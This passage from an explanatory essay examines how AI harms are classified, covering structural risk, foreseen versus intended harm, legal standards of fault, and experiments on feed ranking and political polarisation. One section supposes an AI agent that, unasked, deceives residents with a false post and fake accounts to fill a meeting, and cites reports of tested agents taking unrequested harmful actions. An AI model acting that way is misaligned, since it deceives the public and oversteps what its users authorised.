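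Some models of competition between AI companies avoid this problem by assuming that the companies share the danger. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms share a risk of disaster. The firms can keep racing forever if the risk is low, but not if it is high. The assumption of shared danger fits social instability less well, because a riot is rarely a disaster for the owners of a social media feed. Bengio and colleagues point out that companies have less incentive to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace to their source. Hostility that grows slowly between neighbours has all three features.

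A law that applied to both feeds would remove the advantage of holding out. Zwetsloot and Dafoe say collective rules need a common definition of the problem, agreement on where to draw the line, a way to monitor compliance, and credible punishment for violators. Each would be difficult here. Regulators would have to define a hostile post without banning ordinary political argument, and then check how each company ranked it.

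*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) notes that competition does not always make products less safe, because liability, coordination and the benefits of reliable products can all change the outcome. The table therefore does not describe competition in general, and the effects of competition have to be established in each setting.

### A perspective or a category?

Other researchers soon began to use "structural risk" in different ways. In *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, Clarke and Whittlestone (2022) tried to clear up the confusion. They argue that structural risk is mainly a perspective, a way of examining how incentives make even competent, well-meaning people more likely to do harmful things. Since anyone can examine any risk this way, it makes sense to ask how important incentives are in causing a particular risk, or how far changing them would reduce it, but not what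 proportion of AI risk is structural.

Clarke and Whittlestone still find it useful to discuss two groups of risks, which correspond to Zwetsloot and Dafoe's two directions of influence. The first is AI risks with structural causes, such as the Uber crash. The second is risks that hardly seem to be about AI but that AI makes worse, such as nuclear war after a loss of confidence in deterrence.

Both groups overlap with misuse and accidents. Clarke and Whittlestone accept that the Uber crash was partly an accident, because the engineers showed some incompetence. Misuse can also have a structural cause. In their example, researchers publish language models to gain a reputation or because a publisher requires it, and others then use the models to produce misinformation on a large scale. The foreign operator in version A might have obtained his model this way. Other harms, such as the loss of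 privacy when AI makes surveillance more profitable, need neither malice nor incompetence.

Clarke and Whittlestone warn that defining structural risks as those in which structural causes are especially important would leave the boundaries vague. In a later comment under the post, Clarke is more doubtful. He writes that when something goes wrong, the reason can be malice, incompetence or incentives, and is often a complicated mixture of all three. People could call an event misuse if it was mostly malice, an accident if mostly incompetence, and structural if mostly incentives, but he finds it unclear what "mostly" would mean and thinks classifying events this way adds confusion.

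This criticism counts against treating any of the three labels as an exclusive category, but it applies most strongly to the structural one. Investigators can often find a person who acted maliciously or a component that failed, whereas almost everyone acts under incentives of some kind. Krueger (2023), in *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, considers the large majority of existential risk from AI to be structural, "like climate change". If he is right, the label applies to most such risks and does little to distinguish them. His main objection is to treating accident and misuse as the only possibilities. He also complains that the word "accident" excuses negligence, which the next section discusses.

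### Attempts to classify structural risks

Kilian (2024), in *Beyond Accidents and Misuse*, nevertheless proposes a classification with three parts:

- Antecedent structural causes: existing norms and pressures make AI more dangerous. For example, the norm of sharing software openly can spread a powerful model before anyone understands its flaws.
- Antecedent AI system causes: an AI system changes society. Kilian's leading example is the software that selects content for social media.
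- Deleterious feedback loops: causes and effects reinforce each other. For example, companies hurry to keep up with competitors while governments invest more to keep up with other states, which makes the companies hurry further.

He identifies trust, power and incentives as the underlying drivers and traces them from individuals and companies up to states and the whole world. This helps to find places to intervene. In the case of the feeds, these could include the residents' trust in the police and the platforms' competition for users, as well as the ranking rule.

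Kilian's classification works less well for sorting cases. The two feeds fit all three parts, because competition shaped the ranking rule, the rule changed what people saw, and the system learned from their reactions what to promote next. Kilian admits that the classification is "somewhat of a chicken-and-egg problem" and that structural risks can be framed more clearly as a perspective. He also doesn't keep structural risks separate from misuse. He gives the use of AI to design a biological weapon as an example of a system cause, and his discussion of social media includes Russian election interference. He mostly reports what is "widely believed" about whether feeds polarise people.

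Counting structural risks separately can also mean counting the same danger twice. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts rated risks and could revise their scores after reading each other's comments. The study treats competition between AI developers or states as a separate risk, but one participant revised their scores after concluding that quite severe harms of other kinds could be traced back to competition. Grey and Segerie avoid this double counting by calling such competition a "risk amplifier", which makes other risks more likely or more severe.

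There is little evidence to classify for the newest AI systems. In *How are AI agents used*, Stein (2026) catalogued 177,436 public tools that let AI agents do tasks for a user, such as reading files, sending emails or moving money. Between November 2024 and February 2026, tools that directly change something grew from 27% to 65% of use. Yet Stein describes the structural risks of agents as "mostly theoretical" and not yet realised. Stein bases this judgement on a review of earlier work, since a catalogue of tools cannot show whether they have caused harm. The judgement does not cover feeds, which have been in use for much longer.

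One of Stein's hypothetical examples is an "agent bank run", in which many agents withdraw money at once and leave a bank short of cash. Stopping one customer's agent would make almost no difference, so the risk seems structural. But Stein notes that many agents run on the same underlying models. If one model prompted most of the withdrawals, its developer might be able to prevent the run with a single update, and the risk would no longer pass the one-agent test.

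"Structural" is therefore best understood as a way of looking at any event. It can also describe a kind of risk, in a limited sense, if the person using it states who counts as an agent and what each agent could have done differently. Whether Version B qualifies depends on whether users would leave a platform that changed its ranking rule. Version A has an obvious culprit, but it is still worth asking why the feed rewarded his posts and why the next operator could do the same just as easily. Changing the incentives might help in both cases. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) make a similar point about far more powerful AI in *Misalignment or misuse*, arguing that less intense competition between developers would plausibly reduce the danger both from people who misuse it and from systems that escape human control.

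## Is a harm unintended if the company foresaw it?

The engineers who set the ranking rule in version B of the rumour did not want a riot. But they may have known that the rule would spread false rumours, and some may have warned their managers before the launch. The word "unintended" applies equally to a company that knew this and one that could not have known, so a taxonomy with only misuse and unintended harm puts two very different companies in the same category.

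### Four states of mind

Someone who causes a harm may have had one of four attitudes towards it:

- Aimed at: he wanted the harm, either for its own sake or as a means to something else.
- Foreseen and accepted: he expected the harm, did not want it, and went ahead.
- Foreseeable but not foreseen: he did not expect the harm, but a reasonably careful person in his position would have.
- Unforeseeable: no reasonable amount of care would have revealed it.

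The same deployment decision can fall into any of these categories. Suppose the platform moves all its users to a new ranking rule on Monday, and the riot breaks out on Friday. If the platform's owner wanted unrest before an election and chose the rule because it spreads hostile rumours, he was aiming at the harm. If a trial showed that rumours spread further under the new rule, and managers launched it anyway because it also kept users on the platform longer, they foresaw the harm and accepted it. If nobody checked the trial for rumours, although careful companies would have, the harm was foreseeable but not foreseen.

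As an example of an unforeseeable harm, suppose the rule gives extra reach to posts with a candle emoji because people use candles to mourn. On Thursday, the men planning to attack the hostel adopt the candle as their badge, and the feed spreads their posts across the town.

Whether a harm was foreseeable depends on how precisely one describes it. A careful engineer might have predicted that some symbol would one day change its meaning, but nobody could have predicted the candle incident. This distinction matters more on a large platform. If one alarming post in a million leads to violence and the platform carries five million such posts a year, the company should expect about five violent incidents a year. If they occur independently, the chance of at least one is 1 − e⁻⁵, or 99.3%. The company can be almost certain that its feed will contribute to violence somewhere without knowing where,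 so its managers could truthfully say that they did not foresee a riot in a particular town.

An engineer may foresee a harm that the company's board never hears about, so the claim that "the company foresaw it" is incomplete without details of who foresaw it and when.

### Why people fail to foresee harm

The sociologist Robert Merton set out the main reasons people fail to anticipate the consequences of their actions in "The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action" (1936). People may lack the knowledge they need. They may make mistakes, for example by assuming that what worked before will work again. They may also want the immediate result so much that they do not consider any others, which Merton called the "imperious immediacy of interest". Some people act on basic values they feel bound to follow whatever the results. A public prediction can also change the behaviour it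 describes, as when a warning about a riot keeps people at home.

Some of Merton's reasons excuse people more than others. Ignorance excuses the engineers in the candle case, but it is a poor excuse for a team that could have looked for other effects and measured only clicks because its bonuses depended on them. Merton also pointed out that unanticipated consequences are not always undesirable.

### Foreseen harm and double effect

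Philosophers have long argued about how much it matters whether someone aims at a harm or merely foresees it. According to the doctrine of double effect, people may sometimes cause a harm as a foreseen side effect of pursuing a good end, even though it would be wrong to cause the same harm as a means to that end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* traces the idea to Thomas Aquinas, who used it to defend killing in self-defence. A common illustration compares a bomber pilot who kills civilians to weaken the enemy's resolve with one who attacks a military target knowing that civilians nearby will die. Supporters of the doctrine hold that only the second attack can be permissible, even if both kill the same number of people.

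Joseph Mangan's formulation of 1949 has four conditions, which must all hold at once:

1. The act is good in itself, or at least morally neutral.
2. The person intends the good effect and not the bad one.
3. The bad effect is not the means of producing the good one.
4. There is a proportionately grave reason for allowing the bad effect.

The fourth condition, the proportionality test, usually requires the expected benefit to be large enough to offset the harm. Catholic writers also consider how certain the harm is, how closely it depends on the act, and how strong a duty the person has to prevent it. The political philosopher Michael Walzer added that people who foresee a harm must try to minimise it, even if they have to accept more risk or give up some of the benefit.

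"We foresaw it but did not intend it" is therefore not a defence by itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a doctor could not use this reasoning to justify treating the pain of kidney stones with a lethal dose of morphine. A platform whose trial showed rumours spreading further would have to explain what good the new rule did, why that good outweighed the harm, and whether anyone had looked for a safer rule. Extra advertising income would be a weak answer if a small change to the weights could have prevented much of the harm.

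The third condition is harder to apply to a feed. The company gains nothing from broken windows, so the riot is not a means to its profit. But if angry users click more, and the ranking rule works partly by finding posts that make them angry, then their anger is a means to that profit. It is unclear whether hostility towards the hostel's residents is a separate side effect of that anger or so close to it that the company must intend both. Philosophers call this the problem of closeness, and they have no generally accepted solution.

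Warren Quinn proposed asking instead whether the person who causes the harm deliberately involves the victims in something because their involvement serves his purpose. The platform involves its users in this way because it wants their reactions, but it does not involve the hostel's residents, who might never have opened the app. Quinn thought that harm caused in this way needs a greater benefit to justify it. His test would therefore be stricter about harm to the users than about equal harm to the residents, although the residents had no part in the arrangement and gained nothing from it.

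Some philosophers reject the distinction between intended and foreseen harm and judge an act only by its consequences. Most people seem to make the distinction in at least some cases. *Many Labs 2* (Klein et al., 2018) retested 28 psychology findings with large samples from many places. In one test, 71% of participants thought it permissible to divert a runaway train so that it killed one person instead of five, but only 17% thought it permissible to push a man in front of a train to save five. Pushing someone differs from diverting a train in other ways too, which may account for some of the gap. With another pair of stories, 64% accepted a harm that was a foreseen side effect and 53% accepted one used as a means. More participants accepted the side effect in both comparisons, but the size of the difference depended heavily on the story.

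### What people call intentional

The doctrine works only if people can decide whether a harm was intended before they decide whether it was wrong. In *Intentional Action and Side-Effects in Ordinary Language*, Knobe (2003) found evidence that people often do not judge intent first.

Joshua Knobe gave 78 people in a Manhattan park one of two short stories, chosen at random. In the first, a vice-president tells the chairman of a company that a new programme will increase profits but also harm the environment. The chairman replies that he does not care at all about harming the environment and only wants to make as much profit as he can. The company starts the programme, and the environment is harmed. The second story is the same, but with "help" in place of "harm".

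In both stories, the chairman foresees the side effect and does not care about it. Yet 82% of those who read about the harm said he had caused it intentionally, compared with 23% of those who read about the benefit. In a second experiment, 42 people read about a lieutenant who sent soldiers up a hill, caring only about capturing it. When the move put the soldiers in the line of fire, 77% said he had done so intentionally, compared with 30% when it took them out of danger. Across both experiments, participants gave the characters an average of 4.8 out of 6 for blame when the side effect was harmful and 1.4 for praise when it was helpful. People who gave more blame or praise were also more likely to call the side effect intentional.

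These were small samples from one city, but the result has been replicated. Klein and colleagues repeated the chairman experiment with 7,982 people, who rated on a seven-point scale how intentional the side effect was. The average rating was 5.34 when the side effect was harmful and 2.17 when it was helpful. The gap was 1.75 standard deviations, somewhat larger than the 1.45 in the original. FORRT's *Intentional action and side effects in ordinary language*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists this attempt and one other as successful.

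The meaning of the answers is more disputed. Some philosophers suspect that participants call the harm intentional only because denying it would seem to excuse the chairman. A 2021 experiment by Matthew Lindauer and Nicholas Southwood appeared to support this suspicion. Participants tended to agree with a statement that the chairman did not harm the environment intentionally, but did so knowingly and deserved blame.

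Sytsma, Bishop and Schwenkler, in *Has the Side-Effect Effect been cancelled?*, suspected that participants were agreeing that the chairman deserved blame and overlooking the denial that he acted intentionally. They asked 67 people to rank four statements that combined intention and blame in every possible way. About 52% ranked first the statement that he harmed the environment intentionally and deserved blame, while only 21% preferred the one that he deserved blame but had not acted intentionally. Both statements included blame, so a wish to express it cannot easily explain the choice. The sample was small, but a follow-up with 250 people also counted against that explanation.

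Anyone who sorts AI harms by intent may judge the same evidence differently depending on whether the outcome seems good or bad. Suppose two researchers read an internal memo showing that managers launched a feed knowing it would bring angry crowds onto the streets. If the crowds attack a hostel, both researchers may call the effect intentional. If the crowds peacefully bring down a dictator, they may call it a lucky side effect, although the memo is the same. People also disagree about which political outcomes are good, so coders with different politics might record different intentions for the same event.

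The evidence for that last step is weaker. An experiment with 44 participants suggested that people who are easily disgusted rate a film director's encouragement of gay kissing as more intentional, revealing their disapproval of homosexuality. Klein and colleagues repeated it with 7,117 people and found almost no such effect. Knobe found that changing the outcome from harm to help has a large effect on judgements of intention, but this doesn't establish that differences in moral outlook between coders have a similar effect. Either way, a codebook could reduce the problem by asking what the managers expected and what they wanted, without using the word "intentional".

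### Can an accident be someone's fault?

Krueger objects to dividing AI risks into accidents and misuse because he thinks the most likely kind of disaster fits neither. He was writing about risks to human survival, but his argument also applies to smaller harms. He expects that, unless regulation prevents it, companies will deploy AI recklessly or negligently and let other people suffer the consequences. He argues that calling the result an accident absolves people who should have known better, some of whom almost certainly did know. As he wrote in the discussion below his post, "A known side-effect is not an accident." He also objects to calling it misuse, because that suggests these people wanted the harm, when most were only willing to accept some risk to others for a large personal benefit.

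Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, replied that the word "accident" does not excuse anyone when the subject is a product. People call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing. He thought "structural", the word Krueger prefers, was more likely to excuse people, because it suggests that no particular person or organisation did wrong. Krueger agreed that this was a good point about rhetoric, but still worried that the word "accident" would lead people to think developers need only be more careful, when competition pushes them to be less careful.

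Both men can point to how people use the word "accident". Another participant, Olivier Coutu, noted that road safety specialists are abandoning it. He understood that they were doing so because it suggests nobody is at fault. Steven Byrnes replied that the official inquiry into the Three Mile Island nuclear accident had "accident" in its name and assigned plenty of blame. Since readers understand the word differently, a taxonomy that uses it should specify whether it includes negligence.

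Rob Bensinger, also in the discussion, predicted that if "recklessness" replaced the word, researchers would examine their own feelings, notice nothing reckless, and conclude that the warning was meant for someone else. He wanted them to study the system's properties instead. His point also applies to the four states of mind. They help to assign responsibility after a harm, but engineers looking for dangers before a launch should begin with what the product does.

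Krueger asked Bensinger whether "intended" means that people sought an outcome, or only that it was a known or predictable result of what they did. Much of the argument depends on the answer, and existing taxonomies differ. *The AI risk repository* counts expected outcomes as intentional, so the managers who ignored the trial could count as having acted intentionally. Anderljung and Hazell's definition of misuse would probably exclude them, because they did not seek the harm.

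### What the law does with the middle ground

Criminal courts have to decide how to treat harm that a defendant foresaw but did not intend, because the punishment may depend on what the defendant knew. The Model Penal Code, which the American Law Institute published in 1962 as a guide for US states, defines four levels of guilt. A person acts purposely if he wants the harmful result, and knowingly if he is practically certain of it. He acts recklessly if he consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk. He acts negligently if he should have been aware of such a risk but was not.

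The Code therefore divides harm that someone foresaw and accepted into two grades, according to how likely the person thought it was. Managers who were practically certain that the new feed would cause violence acted knowingly. Managers who thought violence was a serious possibility, and ran the risk without good reason, acted recklessly. The team that never checked its trial might be negligent. The engineers in the candle case committed none of these faults. These comparisons don't imply that the managers would face charges, since a prosecutor would also need a crime that covers what they did.

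Negligence in civil law depends mainly on whether the defendant took reasonable care. The American judge Learned Hand expressed this as a formula in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). A defendant is careless if the burden of a precaution, *B*, is less than the probability of the harm, *P*, multiplied by the size of the loss, *L*:

B < P × L

Suppose a proper trial of the new ranking rule would have cost £50,000 and prevented a riot. If the riot had a 2% chance of happening and would have caused £5 million of damage, the expected loss was £100,000, so skipping the trial was careless. This calculation doesn't require knowing what the managers were thinking, but it does require estimates of the riot's probability and the cost of the damage. Some damage, such as a town's loss of trust in its police, is much harder to price than broken windows.

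Under the rules on defective design, courts look at the product. In the American Law Institute's 1998 restatement of product liability law, a design is defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced its foreseeable risks, and leaving that alternative out made the product not reasonably safe. Lawyers dispute whether a social media feed is a product for this purpose. Where these rules apply, they have an advantage over any test of what a company actually knew, because the company gains less by deliberately avoiding research that might reveal harm.

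The EU AI Act addresses foreseeability with the term "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which means predictable use outside a system's intended purpose, including use that results from interaction with other AI systems. If the resident in version C had asked a shop's customer service chatbot his question, he might have "misused" it in this sense, because the shop should expect customers to ask about the news.

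The neighbours in version B would not have misused the feed under the Act's definition, because they used it as the company intended. The definition covers only uses that depart from a product's purpose, but a company can also foresee harm from intended use. The Act therefore requires providers of high-risk systems to consider the risks of both intended use and foreseeable misuse.

### When no person asked for the harm

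All these distinctions assume that a human chose the harmful act. An AI agent, a system that carries out multi-step tasks with little supervision, can choose a harmful step that nobody requested.

Suppose a residents' group asks an agent to fill the town hall for a meeting about policing. The agent writes a false post that links the hostel to the stabbing and shares it from several fake local accounts it has opened. The hall fills, but nobody in the group asked for a lie or knew about it, and the agent's developer had trained it not to deceive people. The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* (August 2026) describes real cases in which agents under test took harmful actions that nobody had asked for.

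If a taxonomy records only human intentions, the town hall case is an unintended harm. Bengio and colleagues would presumably call it a malfunction. Both labels also fit version C, where the chatbot simply gave a wrong answer, but in the town hall case the agent used deception to complete its task. Training the agent to be more accurate about the news would not have prevented that, but requiring a person to approve new accounts might have.

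Philosophers disagree about whether software can have intentions as people do, but investigators need not settle that first. They can examine whether the agent chose the false post because it would help fill the hall, and whether its calculations included the likely effect on the hostel. The agent's logs would provide some evidence, though a model's written reasoning does not always match the process that produced its actions.

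The word "innocent" also doesn't fully describe the group's intention. Krueger suggests that intentions "are perhaps best thought of as incomplete specifications". The group wanted a full hall and did not add "without lying", because a human organiser would not have needed to be told. If the agent had opened fake accounts the month before and the group had used it again without new restrictions, the group would have been reckless. The company that supplied the agent might have been careless even the first time, if it had skipped tests that would have revealed the behaviour.

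A taxonomy should therefore record each actor's state of mind separately. The table does this for the user, the deployer (the company that makes the system available) and the AI agent. For the agent, "aimed at" and "foreseen" refer only to how it selected its actions.

| | User | Deployer | AI agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Aimed at** | A foreign operator plants a rumour to start a riot | An owner chooses a ranking rule to cause unrest | An agent deceives residents in order to fill a hall, though nobody asked it to |
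| **Foreseen and accepted** | A man spreads a false rumour for advertising income, expecting a riot he does not want | Managers launch a feed after a trial shows that it spreads rumours | An agent's plan includes a prediction that its post will stir up hostility, and it posts anyway |
| **Foreseeable but not foreseen** | A resident shares a rumour without checking it | Managers launch a feed without checking the trial for rumours | An agent posts an alarming invitation without assessing its effects, though it could have |
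| **Unforeseeable** | A mourner posts a candle just after rioters adopt it as their badge | The feed promotes candles because they used to mean only mourning | An agent adds a candle to a notice about a memorial service |

"Misuse" describes the case of the foreign operator. It also describes the case of the owner who wants unrest, if the definition covers a system's owner. It does not describe the case of the agent that fills the hall, because no person used the agent to deceive. Calling the harm in that case "unintended" is accurate for the people involved, but it leaves out how the agent selected the deception.

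The two labels also fail for all three cells in the row for foreseen and accepted harm. The man who wants advertising income misuses the feed to deceive people, but he does not aim to cause the riot. The managers do not aim to cause any harm, but calling the harm "unintended" hides that they had the trial results. The word also hides the agent's prediction of hostility.

In the remaining two rows, "unintended" is accurate for every actor. But it covers both the managers who never checked their trial and those surprised by the candle, and only the first group could have prevented their riot by taking ordinary care.

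## How much do feeds and chatbots in ordinary use affect political division?

The managers who ignored their trial knew what their feed did, at least with rumours. Researchers have since run trials on real feeds, some with the platforms' help and some without. They found that ranking can show people angrier political posts, but its measured effects on how people feel about their opponents are modest, from nothing to about three points on a 100-point scale. Tests of chatbots have found lopsided voting advice, but this doesn't show that anyone followed it.

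### How a ranking rule can favour hostility

Engagement-based ranking scores a post by weighting the predicted chance of each reaction, as in the example of the rumour and the police appeal. The rumour won because people were likely to like it and repost it. Replies can lift a post that few people like, because many people reply in order to object. Suppose two posts about a council meeting compete for the same place in a feed. A calm summary has a 10% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a reply. A post that calls the councillors traitors has a 4% chance of a like and a 6% chance of a reply. Their order depends on the weights:

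| Weight of a like | Weight of a reply | Calm post | Hostile post |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 5 | 0.15 | 0.34 |
| 0.5 | 13.5 | 0.185 | 0.83 |

The hostile post ranks first when a reply counts for more than 1.2 likes. The bottom row uses the weights from X's 2023 code, in which a reply counted for 27 likes.

An engineer might design a feed to favour posts that get replies because she wants users to talk to one another. If her formula has no term for hostility, it counts an angry reply the same as a friendly one, so it ranks hostile posts that draw many replies highly even though she didn't intend to promote them.

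Other signals are just as ambiguous. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) report in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* that Twitter's ranking in April 2023 drew on predictions of ten kinds of engagement. One was lingering on a tweet for at least two minutes. A user may linger because a post interests her or because it appals her.

The example uses invented probabilities, though. If hostile posts did not draw more of the reactions that a platform rewards, the same formula would rank them at the bottom.

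### What Twitter's ranking selected

In February 2023, Milli and colleagues measured how Twitter's engagement-based ranking changed what 806 American users saw. For each user, they collected the first ten tweets the ranked feed would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. The users then rated all the tweets in random order. People who follow angry accounts would see angry posts in either feed, so a difference between the feeds points to the ranking.

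The ranked tweets expressed more hostility towards the reader's political opponents than the chronological ones did, by 0.24 standard deviations. (A standard deviation measures how widely ratings vary. If the ratings followed a bell curve, a typical ranked tweet would be more hostile than about 59% of the chronological ones.) Among political tweets, the ranked ones expressed much more anger, by 0.75 standard deviations. After reading the ranked tweets, readers reported feeling worse about the other side, by 0.17 standard deviations, and slightly better about their own, by 0.08. The researchers got similar results when GPT-4, rather than readers, labelled the tweets' content.

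Participants slightly preferred the ranked tweets overall, but they valued the ranked political tweets less than the chronological political ones. Twitter's own tests had shown that the ranking made people spend more time on the platform. The company could truthfully cite that result in defence of the ranked feed, but it would not show that users wanted the political posts in it.

Asking users what they want would only partly solve the problem. Milli and colleagues built a third feed from the tweets that each person said they valued most. It was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's ranking, but mainly because it dropped attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common. When the researchers broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets, hostility fell sharply and people did not see more posts from their own side. The researchers had only about 20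 tweets per person to choose from, so a platform choosing from millions might get a different result.

Participants gave these ratings straight after reading each tweet, and any hostility they felt towards political opponents could have faded within hours. To learn whether ranking changes attitudes, researchers have to change people's feeds and question them later.

### Experiments that changed people's feeds

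Most such experiments measure affective polarisation, which is dislike of people because they support the other political side. Academics ran the best-known early ones on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 American election, working with Meta, which owns both. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, moved a sample of consenting users to chronological feeds for three months. These users spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources, while those on Facebook saw less uncivil language. The researchers found no significant change in affective polarisation, in the distance between people's positions on issues, or in political knowledge.

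The rise in untrustworthy content implies that the normal ranking had been limiting how much of it users saw, so a chronological feed is not necessarily safer.

*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) examined the common worry that people become hostile because they hear only from their own side. According to *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?*, a Niskanen Center interview with Guess, showing users less from like-minded sources did not change their political attitudes, and neither did reducing reshared posts in a separate experiment.

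In a later study, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) changed only one part of the feed. They recruited 1,256 American users of X in the summer of 2024. A browser extension intercepted each person's "For You" feed, and a language model checked every political post for eight features, including hostility to the other party, support for political violence and opposition to cooperation between the parties. Posts with at least four of these features counted as hostile and made up about 11% of what participants normally saw.

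The extension left feeds unchanged for three days. For the next seven, it moved hostile posts far down the feed for some participants and inserted extra ones for others. Each group had its own control group, whose feeds kept their original order. The day after the treatment ended, participants rated their feelings towards the other party on a "feeling thermometer" from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm).

Compared with their control groups, participants who saw fewer hostile posts rated the other party 2.11 degrees warmer, and those who saw more rated it 2.48 degrees colder. Both estimates are imprecise, since the data are compatible with a warming of 0.15 to 4.06 degrees and a cooling of 0.17 to 4.79 degrees. Short surveys inside the feed found slightly larger effects, as well as changes in anger and sadness that had disappeared by the final survey.

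Piccardi and colleagues compare the two-degree change to about three years of rising hostility between American parties. The comparison conveys the size of the change, but the final survey came only one day after the treatment ended, so the study does not show that a week of treatment can reverse three years of hostility for good.

The effects were about equally large, even though one group's exposure to hostile posts fell by 91% compared with its control group and the other's rose by only 23%. Perhaps adding a few hostile posts near the top of the feed matters more than removing many. The estimates are imprecise enough that the true effects could differ considerably.

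### Would users leave a calmer feed?

The outcome in the story of the two competing feeds depended on how many users would leave if one platform stopped promoting hostile posts. Piccardi and colleagues offer some evidence that few would. Participants who saw fewer hostile posts did not spend significantly less time on X, open it significantly less often or drop out of the study more often.

The trial leaves open whether showing fewer hostile posts would reduce engagement enough to matter to a platform. The researchers told participants to use X every day, so participants could not stop using it as ordinary users might. Differences that were not statistically significant could also matter to a company. In the group that saw fewer hostile posts, people reshared 0.46% of posts, against 0.74% in the control group, and liked 4.15%, against 4.96%. These differences may be due to chance, but if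 they are real, the platform would lose over a third of its reshares. Piccardi and colleagues think that any true effect would be small. A larger and longer trial could settle the question, and X could run one far more easily than a university could.

The same data complicate the calculation about the council meeting. Political posts drew more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts drew no more than moderate ones. The apparent conflict with Milli and colleagues' finding that Twitter's ranking favoured hostility may arise because Piccardi and colleagues studied posts that X's ranking had already selected. A moderate post that gets into the "For You" feed has probably passed the same test of predicted reactions as a hostile one, so it is likely to be unusually engaging for a moderate post. The ranking may also have changed between the two studies, which took place more than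 a year apart.

### Turning the ranking on

In the Meta experiments, researchers turned algorithmic ranking off for people who were already using it. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, tested the effects of turning it on as well as off. In the summer of 2023 they randomly assigned active American users of X to its algorithmic or chronological feed and paid them to keep using that feed for about seven weeks. Of these, 4,965 completed the final survey. About three quarters had been using the algorithmic feed before the experiment, and the rest the chronological one.

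Switching the ranking off did not significantly affect political attitudes, as in the Meta study, but switching it on did. Of the people who stayed on the chronological feed, 19.6% considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 25.2% of those who moved to the algorithmic feed. People who moved were also 7.4 percentage points less likely to have a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky. Over all the questions about policies and current events, their views shifted in a conservative direction by 0.12 standard deviations, a small change that would move someone from the middle of a group of 100 people to about 55th place.

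To explain the asymmetry, Gauthier and colleagues looked at the posts in both feeds and the accounts that people followed. Conservative posts were about 20% more likely to appear in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one, and liberal posts about 3% more likely. The algorithmic feed had fewer posts from news organisations and more from political activists. People who switched to the algorithmic feed began following more conservative activists. Those accounts would still be in their feed if they later returned to the chronological one, so someone who turns the ranking off after several years would still see much of what it introduced.

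Another possible explanation is that users have to choose the chronological feed, and those who do may react differently to new content. Gauthier and colleagues adjusted for age, education and other recorded differences and found the same pattern, but they could not adjust for personality.

People became more conservative on particular issues, but neither their party loyalty nor their dislike of the other party (affective polarisation) rose or fell.

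The experiment measured how the feed affected people, but it does not show whether anyone intended the conservative tilt. It took place after Elon Musk had bought the platform but about a year before he publicly endorsed Trump. Gauthier and colleagues warn that the effects may depend on the owner's preferences, but they also cite earlier research that found a tilt towards right-wing content under the previous owners. A ranking rule may favour one side because somebody wants it to, or because that side's posts happen to draw more reactions.

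### Why the results differ

| Study | Comparison | Treatment | Affective polarisation | Other results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess and colleagues | Ranked and chronological feeds, Facebook and Instagram | Three months | No significant change | Less time on the platforms, different content |
| Milli and colleagues | Ranked and chronological tweets, Twitter | One survey | Worse feelings about the other side straight after reading | Angrier political tweets |
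| Piccardi and colleagues | More or fewer hostile posts in X's ranked feed | Seven days | About two degrees either way | Brief changes in anger and sadness |
| Gauthier and colleagues | Ranked and chronological feeds, X | About seven weeks | No significant change | More conservative views when the ranking was switched on |

Some of these results only appear to conflict. Swapping a ranked feed for a chronological one changes many things at once. On Facebook, users who switched saw more political posts from untrustworthy sources but fewer uncivil posts, and these effects could have cancelled out. Piccardi and colleagues changed only the hostile posts and showed that such posts can affect feelings. Gauthier and colleagues found no detectable effect on feelings from X's whole ranking as it stood in 2023. These findings can both be true if the ranking adds too few hostile posts to make a measurable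 difference.

Findings also depend on which outcome researchers measure. Many people have supported a party for decades, and seven weeks of posts are unlikely to change how they feel about the other one, but they may have no settled view about a recent court case. Researchers who ask only about party feelings could miss a change in opinions, and those who ask only about opinions could mistake such a change for growing hostility.

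Feelings that researchers record right after someone sees a post may fade within hours. Other effects may build up over time, as when a user follows a new account and then sees its posts for years.

The hardest problem is that all these experiments changed what individual users saw while everyone around them carried on as before. Milli and colleagues point out that ranking may also change what people write. Suppose that 5% of a platform's posts are hostile before it introduces ranking. Politicians and activists then notice that their insults reach more people than their arguments do, and they adapt until 14% of new posts are hostile. The chronological feed now shows 14% hostile posts and the ranked feed 16%. An experiment that moves individuals from one feed to the other would measure a difference of two percentage points. The full effect of ranking is 11 points, nine of which also affect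 people on the chronological feed.

These figures are invented, and the hidden effect is zero if writers don't adapt. To measure that effect, a platform would have to change the ranking for whole countries or for large groups of people who mostly read one another.

Experiments in which people leave a platform come slightly closer to an answer, because they remove the accounts people follow as well as the ranking. Gauthier and colleagues cite one in which deactivating Facebook in 2018 reduced political polarisation. In another, during the 2020 election, people who deactivated their accounts reported fewer net votes for Trump, though the effect fell short of the threshold the researchers had set in advance. These experiments are still limited, because the friends and politicians around the participants kept using Facebook.

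### Voting advice from chatbots

Unlike a feed, which selects from what other people have written, a chatbot writes the answer itself. By February 2026 at least 700 million people were using leading AI systems every week, according to Bengio and colleagues, and some of them ask for help with politics.

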